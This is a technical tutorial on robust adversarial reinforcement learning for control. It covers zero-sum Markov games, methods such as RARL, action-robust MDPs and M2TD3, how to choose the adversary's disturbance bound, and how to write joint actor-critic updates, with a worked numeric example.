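# Training a control policy against a learned adversary: gradient-based minimax methods in actor-critic reinforcement learning and why they can be unstable

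## The training problem and the ideas it rests on

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its parameters to collect more reward. The resulting controllers tend to work well in the simulator and less well in environments that differ from it. One remedy is adversarial training, which trains the controller (the protagonist) alongside a second program (the adversary) that learns to disturb it, so that the protagonist can practice coping with disturbances. This sometimes works very well, but it can also fail in ways that training a single controller does not.

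A two-legged robot that learns to walk in a simulator where the floor grips like carpet falls on ice, because its feet never slid during training. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) use this example in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, and point out that nobody can list in advance every physical parameter that might differ between the simulator and the world. They instead treat any such difference as an extra force. Losing friction, for example, has much the same effect as a push on the foot in the direction of the slide. They therefore train an adversary to push the feet when a push does the most harm. The hypothesis is that a protagonist (the walking policy) that stays upright under these pushes has, in effect, already trained on something like ice. This holds only as far as the pushes match the real differences, and a motor that responds late, for instance, is not obviously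 equivalent to a force on the foot.

### One policy and its critic

The state s describes the robot at one time step. For a simple simulated walker, it is 17 numbers, the angles and velocities of the body and joints. The action a is what the controller does in that state, here the commands to six motors. The environment then moves to a new state s′, drawn from a distribution p(s′ | s, a), and returns a reward r(s, a).

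A policy π_θ(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network with parameters θ, and for continuous actions the network commonly outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution. The return is the expected discounted sum of rewards under the policy:

J(θ) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ], with 0 ≤ γ < 1.

The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

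Training means moving θ up the gradient of J. This looks hard, because J depends on the physics of the environment, and the learner may have no formula for the physics. The policy gradient theorem, which Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, present as the basis of actor-critic methods, removes the difficulty. Write Q(s, a) for the return that follows if the robot takes action a in state s and keeps to its policy afterwards. Then

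∇_θ J(θ) = E[ Σ_t γ^t Q(s_t, a_t) ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ].

The learner can estimate the right-hand side by sampling states and actions, without differentiating the physics. It then shifts probability towards actions with high Q.

It still needs Q. It can run the policy to the end many times and average the results, which is unbiased but takes a great many samples. Or it can train a second network to estimate Q. That network is the critic, and the policy that it serves is the actor; hence "actor-critic method". The critic learns from a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

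Q(s, a) = E[ r(s, a) + γ Q(s′, a′) ],

where a′ is the policy's action in the next state. After each recorded step, the learner adjusts the critic to bring the left side closer to the right. The estimate is biased, since it leans on the critic's own guess about s′, but it comes cheaply. Note that the critic is estimating the value of a policy that is itself changing. There are two coupled learning processes here before any adversary arrives.

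### Two policies in a zero-sum game

With an adversary present, the next state depends on both players' actions. The protagonist chooses a from π_θ. The adversary has its own policy, with parameters φ, and chooses a disturbance w. Both see the state and act at the same moment; the environment moves to s′ drawn from p(s′ | s, a, w); the protagonist receives r(s, a, w) and the adversary receives −r(s, a, w). This is a two-player zero-sum Markov game, and its return is

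J(θ, φ) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t, w_t) ].

The training problem is

max over θ, min over φ, of J(θ, φ).

The adversary's actions need a limit, called the disturbance bound. Without one, the adversary can hold the robot down, leaving the policy nothing to learn. If the bound is zero, the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning.

Lloyd Shapley introduced this game in 1953, and *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* credits him with the first proof that the zero-sum version has an equilibrium in policies that depend only on the current state. In *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Littman (1994) brought the game into reinforcement learning, where researchers had until then treated any other agent as a fixed part of the environment.

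That older view is still exactly right in one case, when φ is frozen. The adversary is then part of the environment, and finding the θ that maximises J(θ, φ) is an ordinary single-policy problem. Its solution is the protagonist's best response to φ. Likewise, the adversary's best response to a frozen θ is the φ that minimises J(θ, φ). Both equilibrium concepts build on these best responses.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair (θ*, φ*) in which each policy is a best response to the other:

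J(θ, φ*) ≤ J(θ*, φ*) ≤ J(θ*, φ) for all θ and φ.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to a policy, and a follower sees it and plays a best response. The leader anticipates this response when choosing its policy. When the protagonist leads, θ* maximises the worst-case return, min over φ of J(θ, φ), and φ* is a best response to θ*.

### Why the order of max and min matters

Suppose a robot must brace to the left or to the right before a push comes from one side. It scores +1 if it braces against the correct side and −1 if not. If the robot commits first and the adversary knows which side it chose, the push comes from the other side and the score is −1. If the adversary commits first and the robot knows its choice, the score is +1. So max-min is −1, min-max is +1, and no pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium, because one player can always gain by switching.

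The order no longer matters if both players can randomise. A robot that braces left half the time scores 0 on average against any push, and an adversary that pushes from a random side holds any robot to an average of 0. Littman's paper also includes a simple game whose optimal policy is probabilistic. When states and actions are finite and players may randomise freely, a zero-sum Markov game always has a Nash equilibrium, and max-min equals min-max.

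This guarantee no longer holds when the policies are neural networks. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* that, as a function of the network parameters, J is in general neither concave in θ nor convex in φ, and the classical theorem for swapping max and min requires both. The bracing game also suggests that the networks may be unable to express the mixture that would close the gap, since a network that outputs a single Gaussian cannot put half its probability near "far left" and half near "far right" with little in between.

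Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, give a smooth example with only two parameters, J(θ, φ) = sin(θ + φ). For any θ, the adversary can choose φ to bring J down to −1, and for any φ, the protagonist can choose θ to bring it up to +1. Both slopes are zero only at crests, where the adversary can lower J by changing φ, and at troughs, where the protagonist can raise J by changing θ. So no Nash equilibrium exists in these parameters, not even a local one. A Stackelberg equilibrium does exist, and Jin and colleagues show that one exists whenever J is continuous and the parameters range over closed and bounded sets. However, it can still be a poor solution. In the sine example, every θ is an equilibrium choice for the leader because every θ has the same worst-case return, −1, which is the lowest possible value of J.

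The two concepts are closer than this makes them look. If a Nash equilibrium does exist in a zero-sum game, then

J(θ*, φ*) = min_φ J(θ*, φ) ≤ max_θ min_φ J(θ, φ) ≤ min_φ max_θ J(θ, φ) ≤ max_θ J(θ, φ*) = J(θ*, φ*),

and since the two ends are equal, everything in between is equal as well. The Nash policy θ* is then also a Stackelberg policy. An awkward shape does not rule this out. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, study linear systems with quadratic costs, where the objective lacks the convenient shape in both players' parameters and yet, under standard conditions, every point with zero gradient is a Nash equilibrium. What one loses with neural networks is the assurance that the order is harmless. Whether it does harm in a particular robot task is a separate matter.

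When the order does matter, the Stackelberg version with the protagonist leading is preferable. Huang and colleagues argue for it on the grounds that engineers fix the policy before deploying it, and only then does it encounter real conditions. The worst-case return of a fixed θ is a lower bound on its return under every disturbance the adversary's policies can produce. The opposite order, min over φ of max over θ, describes a robot that can retrain after seeing the disturbance, which a deployed robot usually cannot do. Real conditions such as ice do not change in response to the robot's policy. The follower represents the engineer's uncertainty about which conditions will occur, and planning for the worst of them can be too cautious.

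Pinto and colleagues treated the minimax and Nash solutions as equivalent, citing earlier theory about such games. Huang and colleagues correctly object that the equivalence need not hold when the game is played over network parameters. As a result, the return at the pair (θ, φ) where joint training ends need not be the worst case for θ, since the adversary may still be far from a best response.

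### Where the idea came from

The idea of designing against a worst-case disturbance comes from H-infinity control, a branch of control engineering that deals with errors in the model of the system. An error in the model makes the real state drift away from the predicted one, and one can describe the drift as a disturbance w acting on a correct model. It is not ordinary noise, because it depends on what the system is doing, so the usual assumption of independent Gaussian noise may fail. H-infinity control therefore assumes nothing about its distribution. It looks for a controller that keeps the total squared error z below κ² times the total squared disturbance, for every possible disturbance. (The usual symbol for κ is γ, which here is the discount factor.) Written as a game over costs, which the controller u lowers and the disturbance raises, the problem is

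min over u, max over w, of ∫ ( |z|² − κ² |w|² ) dt.

The second term penalizes the adversary for every push. If κ is too small, the penalty is too weak for the game to have a usable solution.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a 2000 conference paper by Morimoto and Doya that became a journal article in 2005, turned this into a learning algorithm by adding a "disturber" to the usual actor and critic. The actor's reward gained a bonus of κ²|w|² for withstanding a disturbance w. A single critic learned the value of the combined reward, and its prediction error drove the updates of the actor and disturber in opposite directions. Morimoto and Doya first tested the algorithm on a pendulum close to the upright position, where the dynamics are nearly linear and H-infinity theory gives the exact answer. The learned actor and disturber nearly matched that answer, though learning started from a controller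 that already stabilised the pendulum. They then trained on the full task of swinging up a 1 kg pendulum with a friction coefficient of 0.01. The robust controller could also swing up a 3 kg pendulum with friction of 0.3, while a standard reinforcement learning controller could not. The standard controller needed fewer swings on the original pendulum, so robustness reduced nominal performance even in this small example.

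Zhang and colleagues trace the line from that work to the 2017 paper by Pinto and colleagues, whose method is called RARL. RARL uses neural networks for both policies, replaces the pendulum with simulated robots, and trains the policies in alternating blocks, freezing one while the other learns. It also caps the size of pushes instead of penalizing them. The game has hardly changed since. *UACER* (2025) and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) both start from the same zero-sum Markov game and the same opposed objectives.

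### Three things called "stability"

Papers on this subject use one word for three properties, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

In much of machine learning, stable training means that the parameters, here θ and φ, converge instead of circling or growing without bound. This is largely what Huang and colleagues mean by "training instability" in RARL. They blame it partly on each player's environment changing as the other learns.

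Control engineers use "stability" to mean a property of the robot under a fixed policy. In *Reinforcement learning for control*, Buşoniu, de Bruin and colleagues (2018) informally define a system as stable if its state stays bounded for all future time when it starts within some bounded distance of its target. A stronger version also requires the state to approach the target. They helpfully reserve "stability" for this behavior of the system and use "convergence" for the learning algorithm.

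The return does not reliably show whether a system is stable in the engineer's sense. Suppose a policy lets the state grow by 10 per cent at every step, and the cost is the square of the state. The cost then grows by 21 per cent a step. With γ = 0.8 the discounted sum is still finite, about 31 times the initial cost, even though the state grows without bound. With γ = 0.99 the sum is finite only if the state grows by less than about half a per cent a step. Buşoniu and colleagues warn that a policy can be optimal for a discounted objective and still fail to stabilise the system, unless γ is close enough to 1. Without discounting, as in the linear systems that Zhang and colleagues study, the cost may not be well defined once the system is unstable, and learning cannot continue.

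The remaining sense of stability is consistency across repeated training runs. Training starts from random parameters and uses random samples, so two runs that differ only in the random seed can produce very different policies. As evidence that RARL "improves training stability", Pinto and colleagues report a higher average reward and a smaller spread across 50 seeds per task. Measuring this consistency takes many runs, and Buşoniu and colleagues note that papers in deep reinforcement learning often include too few for statistical significance.

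A training run can easily have one of these properties without the others. Parameters can converge to a policy under which the robot's state grows without limit, and a robot can stay upright while θ and φ cycle. Runs can also give similar results because they all fail. In Huang and colleagues' highway-merging task, a zero-sum adversary learned within about 20 iterations to block the lane completely, and the protagonist's reward stayed at its lowest possible value for the rest of training.

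## Choosing what the adversary can do

The designer decides where the adversary acts, what it observes before acting, and how large its disturbance may be. These decisions determine which real-world errors the control policy trains against and whether it can learn at all.

Researchers have tried four kinds of adversary, which can push on the robot's body, tamper with the protagonist's action, set physical parameters such as mass and friction, or corrupt the protagonist's observations. Training with corrupted observations prepares a policy for faulty sensors but does not change the physics, so *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) treats corrupted observations as a separate problem from altered dynamics.

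### Pushing on the body

Simple mechanics gives a rough estimate of the force that would have the same effect as a modelling error. A 5 kg robot standing still presses on the floor with about 49 N. If the friction coefficient falls from 1.0 to 0.4, the floor resists sliding with up to 29 N less, so an adversary that can push the foot sideways with 29 N can reproduce this loss. A sideways push of 60 N is more than any loss of friction could account for, since even a frictionless floor would take away only 49 N. An unexpected 1 kg payload acts like an extra 10 N downwards, plus 1 N opposing the acceleration for each m/s². The location of the push also matters, and an adversary that can push only on the feet imitates a payload on the torso badly.

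*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL) uses this channel in five tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with forces hand-picked for each task. The last two columns give the reward of each method's best policy with no adversary present.

| Task | Adversary's forces | Ordinary training | RARL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InvertedPendulum (pole on a cart) | 2D, on the centre of the pole | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
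| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 2D, on the torso and each foot | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer (three links in a viscous fluid) | 3D, on the centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 2D, on the foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2D (two-legged walker) | 2D, on each foot | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

Both players were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. They learned in alternating blocks with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much a policy can change in one update. The baseline was TRPO without an adversary. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different seeds, for 100 iterations on the pendulum and 500 on the other tasks.

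According to its abstract, RARL beats the baseline even without an adversary. On the four harder tasks, this is true of the mean over the 50 policies. For the best policies, it is true only on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, where the gain is 7 or 8 per cent. On Swimmer and Hopper, RARL's best policies are about 1 per cent worse. The claim of better training stability refers to variation between seeds and is based on the same 50 runs.

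To test robustness, Pinto and colleagues first froze each protagonist and trained a new adversary against it. RARL policies did better, as expected, since they had trained against similar adversaries. The more interesting tests changed the simulator's mass and friction, which had stayed at their standard values while both sets of policies trained. The RARL policies generally kept more of their reward under these changes. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) found that, with a newer method, training against forces alone also helped when mass changed, though not uniformly across tasks.

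When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the learned adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further to save the pole. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could slow down. In Hopper, the adversary pushed up on the foot while it touched the ground, which reduced friction and caused the kind of lost grip that motivated the method.

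Pinto and colleagues also warned that very large forces bias the sampled experience and "make the learning unstable", and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the protagonist from succeeding. The scheme is still in use. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies it to small aircraft, using the newer optimiser PPO instead of TRPO.

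### Tampering with the action

Forces on the body require a simulator that can apply them. An adversary that works through the protagonist's own motors needs no such access. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined two versions, both with a single strength parameter α between 0 and 1:

- In the probabilistic action robust Markov decision process (PR-MDP), the environment executes a with probability 1 − α and w with probability α.
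- In the noisy action robust Markov decision process (NR-MDP), it executes the blend (1 − α)a + αw at every step.

Tessler and colleagues liken the PR-MDP to sudden pushes and the NR-MDP to a constant interfering force, such as the effect of a heavier body. If commands run from −1 to 1 and α = 0.1, an NR-MDP adversary that always plays w = −a turns each command a into 0.9a − 0.1a = 0.8a. For a cart on a level track, this is the same as making the cart 25 per cent heavier. The match is looser for a legged robot, because extra mass also loads its joints when the motors are idle. An NR-MDP adversary can also imitate a motor that responds late, as long as commands change slowly, because the old command then differs little from the current one.

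The adversary is limited to what the motors can do. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, note that the NR-MDP covers only changes in dynamics that a change of action can simulate. For instance, RARL's adversary can push the pole directly, while an action adversary on the same task can act only through the cart's motor. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a formulation similar to the NR-MDP, in which the adversary adds a perturbation of at most ε to each component of the action. This does not scale down the protagonist's action, but the sum can exceed what the motors can deliver.

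The PR-MDP has unusually good theory. If V is the value of a state under optimal play, then

V(s) = (1 − α) max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ] + α min over w of [ r(s, w) + γ E V(s′) ].

Each bracket contains only one player's action, so neither player gains by guessing what the other will do in the current step. Tessler and colleagues deduce that some deterministic policy is optimal, and that max-min equals min-max even when both players use deterministic policies. The robot therefore doesn't need to randomise, as it did in the bracing game.

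They also give an algorithm. In each round, it computes the protagonist's best response to the current adversary, finds the adversary policy that does the most harm one step ahead, and moves the adversary a fraction η of the way towards that policy. Each round multiplies the distance to the equilibrium value by at most 1 − η + γη. With γ = 0.99 and η = 1, this is 0.99, which guarantees a hundredfold reduction in about 460 rounds. The algorithm is connected to gradient training because the gradient of the return is enough to find that most harmful policy. The theorem assumes finitely many states and exact computation, so it does not cover neural networks.

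In the NR-MDP, the environment executes a weighted average of the two actions, so the argument no longer holds. Tessler and colleagues give an example with one state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the executed action. With α = 0.1, if the protagonist always plays 1, the adversary plays −1 and the protagonist earns (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64, which is the most any deterministic policy can earn. If the protagonist instead plays 1 or −1 with equal probability, the adversary does best by playing 0, and the protagonist earns 0.81.

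Tessler and colleagues prove that every deterministic policy is suboptimal in one particular NR-MDP, so a gradient method restricted to deterministic policies is suboptimal there too. Kamalaruban and colleagues describe this proof more broadly, as showing that applying deterministic policy gradient steps to the NR-MDP is strictly suboptimal, but another NR-MDP may have a deterministic optimum. Separately, Tessler and colleagues point out that the adversary's update in an NR-MDP requires solving a small min-max problem, which a single gradient call does not do. The iteration converges here too if that problem is solved exactly. The gradient version takes less computation but lacks this guarantee, and Tessler and colleagues call their own use of it a heuristic.

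Their experiments used DDPG, an actor-critic method for deterministic policies. They tuned on Hopper, trying α at 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 with five seeds per configuration, and tested the resulting policies without an adversary on body masses not used in training. The PR-MDP did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. The NR-MDP was often competitive but showed no clear pattern, and slight changes in settings could change its performance radically. They then used α = 0.1 on other MuJoCo tasks without retuning, and in most of them both versions beat ordinary DDPG, with and without perturbations.

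Two results were unexpected. Giving the adversary more updates than the protagonist made the final policy worse, although the order of max and min should not matter in the PR-MDP. On InvertedPendulum, the PR-MDP did worse than ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit the pendulum, or that the adversary was too strong for a balancing task. The tests are also milder than the worst case the theory considers, because they perturb the policy with random actions and changed masses instead of a newly trained adversary. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which proposes a rival method, compared the two in some experiments and found the PR-MDP "lacking in robustness".

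### Setting the physics

If the engineer can list the uncertain parameters and their ranges, the adversary can choose their values directly. Its action w then consists of these values, such as a friction coefficient and a torso mass, which stay fixed for an episode. Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022) built the M2TD3 method on this idea in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness*. Such an adversary can represent only the errors on the list, a limitation that Pinto and colleagues hoped to avoid by having the adversary apply forces instead.

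M2TD3 extends TD3, a refinement of DDPG. The critic takes the parameters w as an extra input, Q(s, a, w), while the protagonist receives only the state, as it would in deployment. The method keeps five candidates for the worst w. Every second step, it uses the critic to score all five on a batch of recorded states and picks the one with the lowest predicted return. It then takes a gradient step on θ to raise the predicted return under that candidate, and a gradient step on the candidate to lower it.

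With one candidate, the search can get stuck at a local minimum, and the protagonist then becomes robust only around that point. M2TD3 therefore keeps several candidates and replaces one with a random candidate if it comes too close to another or is rarely the worst. On the pendulum with an uncertain pole mass, the worst-case reward was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten.

Tanabe and colleagues tested 19 tasks with one to three uncertain parameters, training ten policies per task. They evaluated each policy at ten values of every parameter, in all combinations, and recorded the lowest average reward. They mainly compared their method with domain randomisation, which draws the parameters at random, without an adversary. The table lists worst-case rewards for five of the tasks.

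| Uncertain parameter | Range (default) | Ordinary TD3 | Domain randomisation | RARL, adapted | M2TD3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum, pole mass | 1–31 (4.9) | 24 | 318 | 153 | 822 |
| Walker, friction | 0.1–4 (0.7) | 680 | 2,190 | 90 | 2,830 |
| Hopper, friction | 0.1–3 (1.0) | 400 | 528 | 332 | 621 |
| Hopper, friction | 0.1–2 (1.0) | 2,840 | 3,420 | 510 | 2,880 |
| HalfCheetah, friction | 0.1–3 (0.4) | 30 | 6,760 | −520 | 5,270 |

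M2TD3 had a better worst case than domain randomisation in 13 of the 19 tasks. It beat RARL in all 19, even when Tanabe and colleagues ran it on DDPG, which they had used for RARL. But the adversary in this version of RARL chooses parameters instead of applying forces to the body, so these results are weak evidence about the original version. Tanabe and colleagues also report that M2TD3 did better in a variant with external forces.

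Training against an adversary could greatly reduce average performance without improving the worst case. On HalfCheetah with friction from 0.1 to 4, M2TD3 and domain randomisation had nearly the same worst case (3,140 and 3,190), but M2TD3's average over the range was about a third lower. Domain randomisation also did better on both of the narrower ranges in the table. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that performance hardly varies over a small range, so maximising the average also produces a good worst case. This fits Hopper, but it fits HalfCheetah less well, because the ordinary policy collapses somewhere in HalfCheetah's narrow range and domain randomisation still does better. Their other suggestion, that the max-min search settled on a poor policy, seems more likely for HalfCheetah.

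### What the adversary sees, and when it chooses

RARL's players act simultaneously, so the adversary picks w without seeing a. This matters if the protagonist randomises. In the squared-action example, the mixed policy earns 0.81 only because the adversary cannot predict whether the command will be 1 or −1. An adversary that saw the command first would always push against it and hold the reward to 0.64. Against a deterministic policy, seeing the command gives no advantage, because an adversary that sees the state can learn what the command will be. Whether the adversary should see the command depends on which error it represents, since wind does not depend on the motor command but the shortfall of a weak motor does.

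How often the adversary can change its choice probably matters more. An adversary that resets the friction at every step can make the floor slippery as the foot lands and sticky as it lifts, which is unrealistic. Tanabe and colleagues compared their method, whose adversary fixes its choice for the episode, with M3DDPG, whose critic assumes the worst parameters afresh at each step. When both methods were built on DDPG, theirs had the better worst-case score in 17 of 19 tasks. On the pendulum with uncertain pole mass, it scored 649 and M3DDPG scored 109. Some of the gap may arise because their method also keeps several candidates for the worst parameters, but they plausibly attribute it to M3DDPG training against a stronger adversary than the problem contains. The adversary should choose once per episode when it represents a manufacturing error, but at every step when it represents gusts.

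### How large the first bound should be

If a cart's motor delivers at most 10 N and the adversary can push along the same track with 10 N, the adversary can cancel every command, and no amount of training will solve the task. In the NR-MDP this happens at α = 0.5.

Learning can fail well before that. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a protagonist that never succeeds loses the reward signal it needs to improve and may get trapped in a poor region of the state space. In their example, a robot can recover from a strong push on open ground, but the same push on a narrow bridge makes crossing practically impossible. If there is another route, the robot should learn to take it. If the bridge is the only way, the push must be weak enough for the robot to survive it there, but applying that limit to the whole task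 may make the adversary too weak everywhere else. Some methods therefore vary the bound during training.

Training against a weak adversary is wasted effort, and an adversary can be weak even when its range looks generous. In the Hopper rows of the table, a policy with no robust training scores 2,840 in the worst case when friction varies between 0.1 and 2, against 3,010 at the default friction, so there is little for an adversary to exploit. When the range extends to 3, the worst case drops to 400. The damage comes from floors with too much grip, which an engineer who considered only slippery floors would have missed.

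Schott and colleagues provide a useful criterion for "too strong". They ask whether the best policy adapted to an attack can still recover a chosen fraction c of the gap between the worst-case return and the nominal one. They apply it state by state, but a cruder version for the whole task is enough for a first bound. Let J₀ be the nominal return and J_fail the return of a robot that fails at once. The bound is acceptable if a protagonist trained under it can reach

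J_fail + c (J₀ − J_fail).

With J₀ = 3,000, J_fail = 200 and c = 0.5, the threshold is 1,600. The choice of c is a judgment about how much performance the application can spare. The first bound can then be found as follows:

1. Convert the largest error expected in deployment into the units of the channel, as with the 29 N of lost friction above. For physical parameters, the bound is the range itself. For an action adversary with no better information, start at α = 0.1, the value that Tessler and colleagues settled on and Kamalaruban and colleagues reused.
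2. Train an ordinary policy, freeze it, and train an adversary against it at this bound. With one or two physical parameters, a grid search is more reliable. If the return barely falls, the policy already copes with these errors, or the adversary has not learned. Try a longer run and a second seed before raising the bound, and raise it only if larger errors are realistic.
3. Freeze the adversary and train a new protagonist against it. If the new protagonist stays below the threshold, halve the bound and go back to step 2.
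4. Start joint training at the bound that survives, with a second run at half that value for comparison.

Step 3 works because the best return against one fixed adversary is at least as high as the best worst-case return against all of them. If no policy does well against the fixed adversary, none will do well in the full game. A failed run may also mean that the learner needs more time, so it helps to check that the same learner solves the task with the adversary switched off. A successful run is weaker evidence, because the frozen adversary learned to beat a different policy, and a new adversary may find pushes that the protagonist cannot withstand.

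## Writing the joint update for two actors and their critics

Once the disturbance bound is set, we can write a program that trains both policies together. The easiest version to follow uses deterministic policies. For each state, the protagonist's network outputs one command a = π_θ(s), and the adversary's network outputs one disturbance w = μ_φ(s). This is DDPG, the method Tessler and colleagues used in their experiments, with a second actor added. The algorithm below follows *Taming the Adversary* but omits its modified gradient, which is meant to restrain the adversary.

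### The deterministic version, line by line

The program trains three networks: the two actors and a joint critic Q(s, a, w), which estimates the return that follows when the protagonist plays a and the adversary plays w in state s. It also keeps a slowly changing copy of each network, called a target network and written π′, μ′ or Q′, and a replay buffer, which stores past steps for reuse. At every time step it does the following:

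1. Apply a = π_θ(s) + noise and w = μ_φ(s) + noise, clipping both to their allowed ranges. Observe the reward r and the next state s′.
2. Store (s, a, w, r, s′) in the buffer and draw a random batch of stored transitions.
3. For each transition in the batch, compute the target y = r + γ Q′(s′, π′(s′), μ′(s′)). Move the critic's parameters down the gradient of the average of (y − Q(s, a, w))².
4. Move θ up the gradient of the average of Q(s, π_θ(s), μ_φ(s)), holding φ and the critic fixed.
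5. Move φ down the gradient of the same average, holding θ and the critic fixed.
6. Move each target network a small fraction τ of the way towards the network it copies, for example θ′ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ′.

Steps 4 and 5 estimate the two policy gradients of the game:

∇_θ J = E[ ∇_θ π_θ(s) · ∇_a Q(s, a, μ_φ(s)) ], evaluated at a = π_θ(s)

∇_φ J = E[ ∇_φ μ_φ(s) · ∇_w Q(s, π_θ(s), w) ], evaluated at w = μ_φ(s)

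In the protagonist's formula, the chain rule multiplies ∇_a Q, the change in predicted return per unit change in motor command, by ∇_θ π_θ, the change in the command per unit change in the network's parameters. The adversary's formula does the same through w. As in the single-policy case, neither formula requires a derivative of the physics. The expectation is over the states that the two current policies visit, with later visits discounted. A batch from the buffer only approximates this expectation, since older policies produced much of the data.

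If the episode ended because the robot fell at s′, there is no future reward to estimate, so y is just r. If the episode only ran out of time, the target should keep its second term, because the robot could have continued from s′. The noise on w is as necessary as the noise on a. Without it, the buffer would contain hardly any variation in the disturbance at a given state, and the critic would have little basis for estimating ∇_w Q, which is the adversary's only learning signal. The target networks change slowly, which keeps the critic from being trained toward its own latest predictions. At τ = 0.005, a target network closes half of the gap between its weights and those of the network it tracks in about 140 updates.

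Lee and Lee (2025), in *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, add the refinements of TD3 to this scheme. They train two joint critics and use the more pessimistic prediction in the target, which is the higher one because they work with costs rather than rewards. They also add a little clipped noise to both target actions, so that a narrow spike in the critic's estimate distorts the target less.

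TD3 uses the lower of two critics' predictions because an actor trained to maximize an imperfect critic drifts towards actions whose return the critic overestimates. But an adversary trained to minimize the same critic drifts towards disturbances whose return the critic underestimates, and using the lower prediction makes that error worse.

### One step with numbers

A toy problem makes the update easy to check. Suppose there is a single state and no future, and the parameters are the actions themselves. Let

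Q(a, w) = −a² + aw + w²,

with a = 1, w = 0.5 and a step size of 0.1 for both players. The slopes are

∂Q/∂a = −2a + w = −1.5 and ∂Q/∂w = a + 2w = 2.

In a simultaneous update, the protagonist takes a gradient ascent step to 1 + 0.1 × (−1.5) = 0.85, and the adversary takes a gradient descent step to 0.5 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.30.

If the protagonist moves first and the adversary then recomputes its slope, that slope is 0.85 + 1 = 1.85. The adversary moves to 0.5 − 0.185 = 0.315, so the alternating update ends at (0.85, 0.315). Q rises from −0.25 to about −0.05 after the protagonist's move, then falls to about −0.36 after the adversary's.

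The example also works as a unit test. If this function replaces the critic for one round of the training code, the result exposes any wrong sign, and the value of w shows whether the code updates the actors simultaneously or alternately. Published pseudocode can be ambiguous about this. Lee and Lee first write the adversary's gradient at the protagonist's new parameters, which is an alternating update. Their practical version then defines one loss for both actors, and a program that computes both gradients from that loss before applying either updates the actors simultaneously.

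### One joint critic or one for each player

Many programs instead give each player its own critic. The protagonist's critic takes only (s, a), and the adversary's takes only (s, w). *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2020) did this for robot hands and arms. *UACER* and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, whose method is called RACER, also use separate critics.

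Separate critics are convenient because the programmer can run two copies of an existing single-policy learner, one with reward r and one with −r. Each copy can then use a pessimistic estimate of its own return, whereas a shared TD3 target is pessimistic for only one player. Separate critics also suit players with different observations or with rewards that are not exact opposites. They do not need a record of the other player's action, which matters on hardware, where the adversary may be a disturbance such as wind that nobody has measured.

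The drawback of a critic that takes a but not w as input is that its old data becomes outdated when the adversary changes. The disturbance is then part of the environment's dynamics, so transitions collected against an early, weak adversary reflect dynamics that no longer apply. With a joint critic, which also takes w as input, those transitions are still correct examples of what that w does in that state.

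A joint critic also lets both players learn from every simulator step. *UACER* and *RACER*, by contrast, keep a separate buffer for each player. In *UACER*'s algorithm, steps collected while the adversary trains go only into the adversary's buffer, so the protagonist never learns from them.

For a strictly zero-sum game in a simulator, with a replay buffer, the joint critic looks like the better default. This judgment comes from reasoning about how the data work, not from a measured advantage. *UACER*'s ablations vary the number of critics and how they are combined, but not whether a critic takes both actions as input.

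### What changes with soft actor-critic

Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains random policies and pays each one a bonus for staying random. The bonus is proportional to the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its actions are. With separate critics and a bonus weight β, the protagonist's target becomes

y = r + γ [ min( Q′₁(s′, a′), Q′₂(s′, a′) ) − β log π_θ(a′ | s′) ],

where a′ is a fresh sample from the current policy. The logarithm is low for an unlikely action, so subtracting it rewards variety. The actor moves θ up the gradient of

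E[ Q(s, a) − β log π_θ(a | s) ].

To differentiate through a random action, the program computes it as the network's mean plus its standard deviation times a random number, and holds that number fixed while taking the gradient. The algorithm uses no target copy of the actor, and the policy's randomness replaces the exploration noise.

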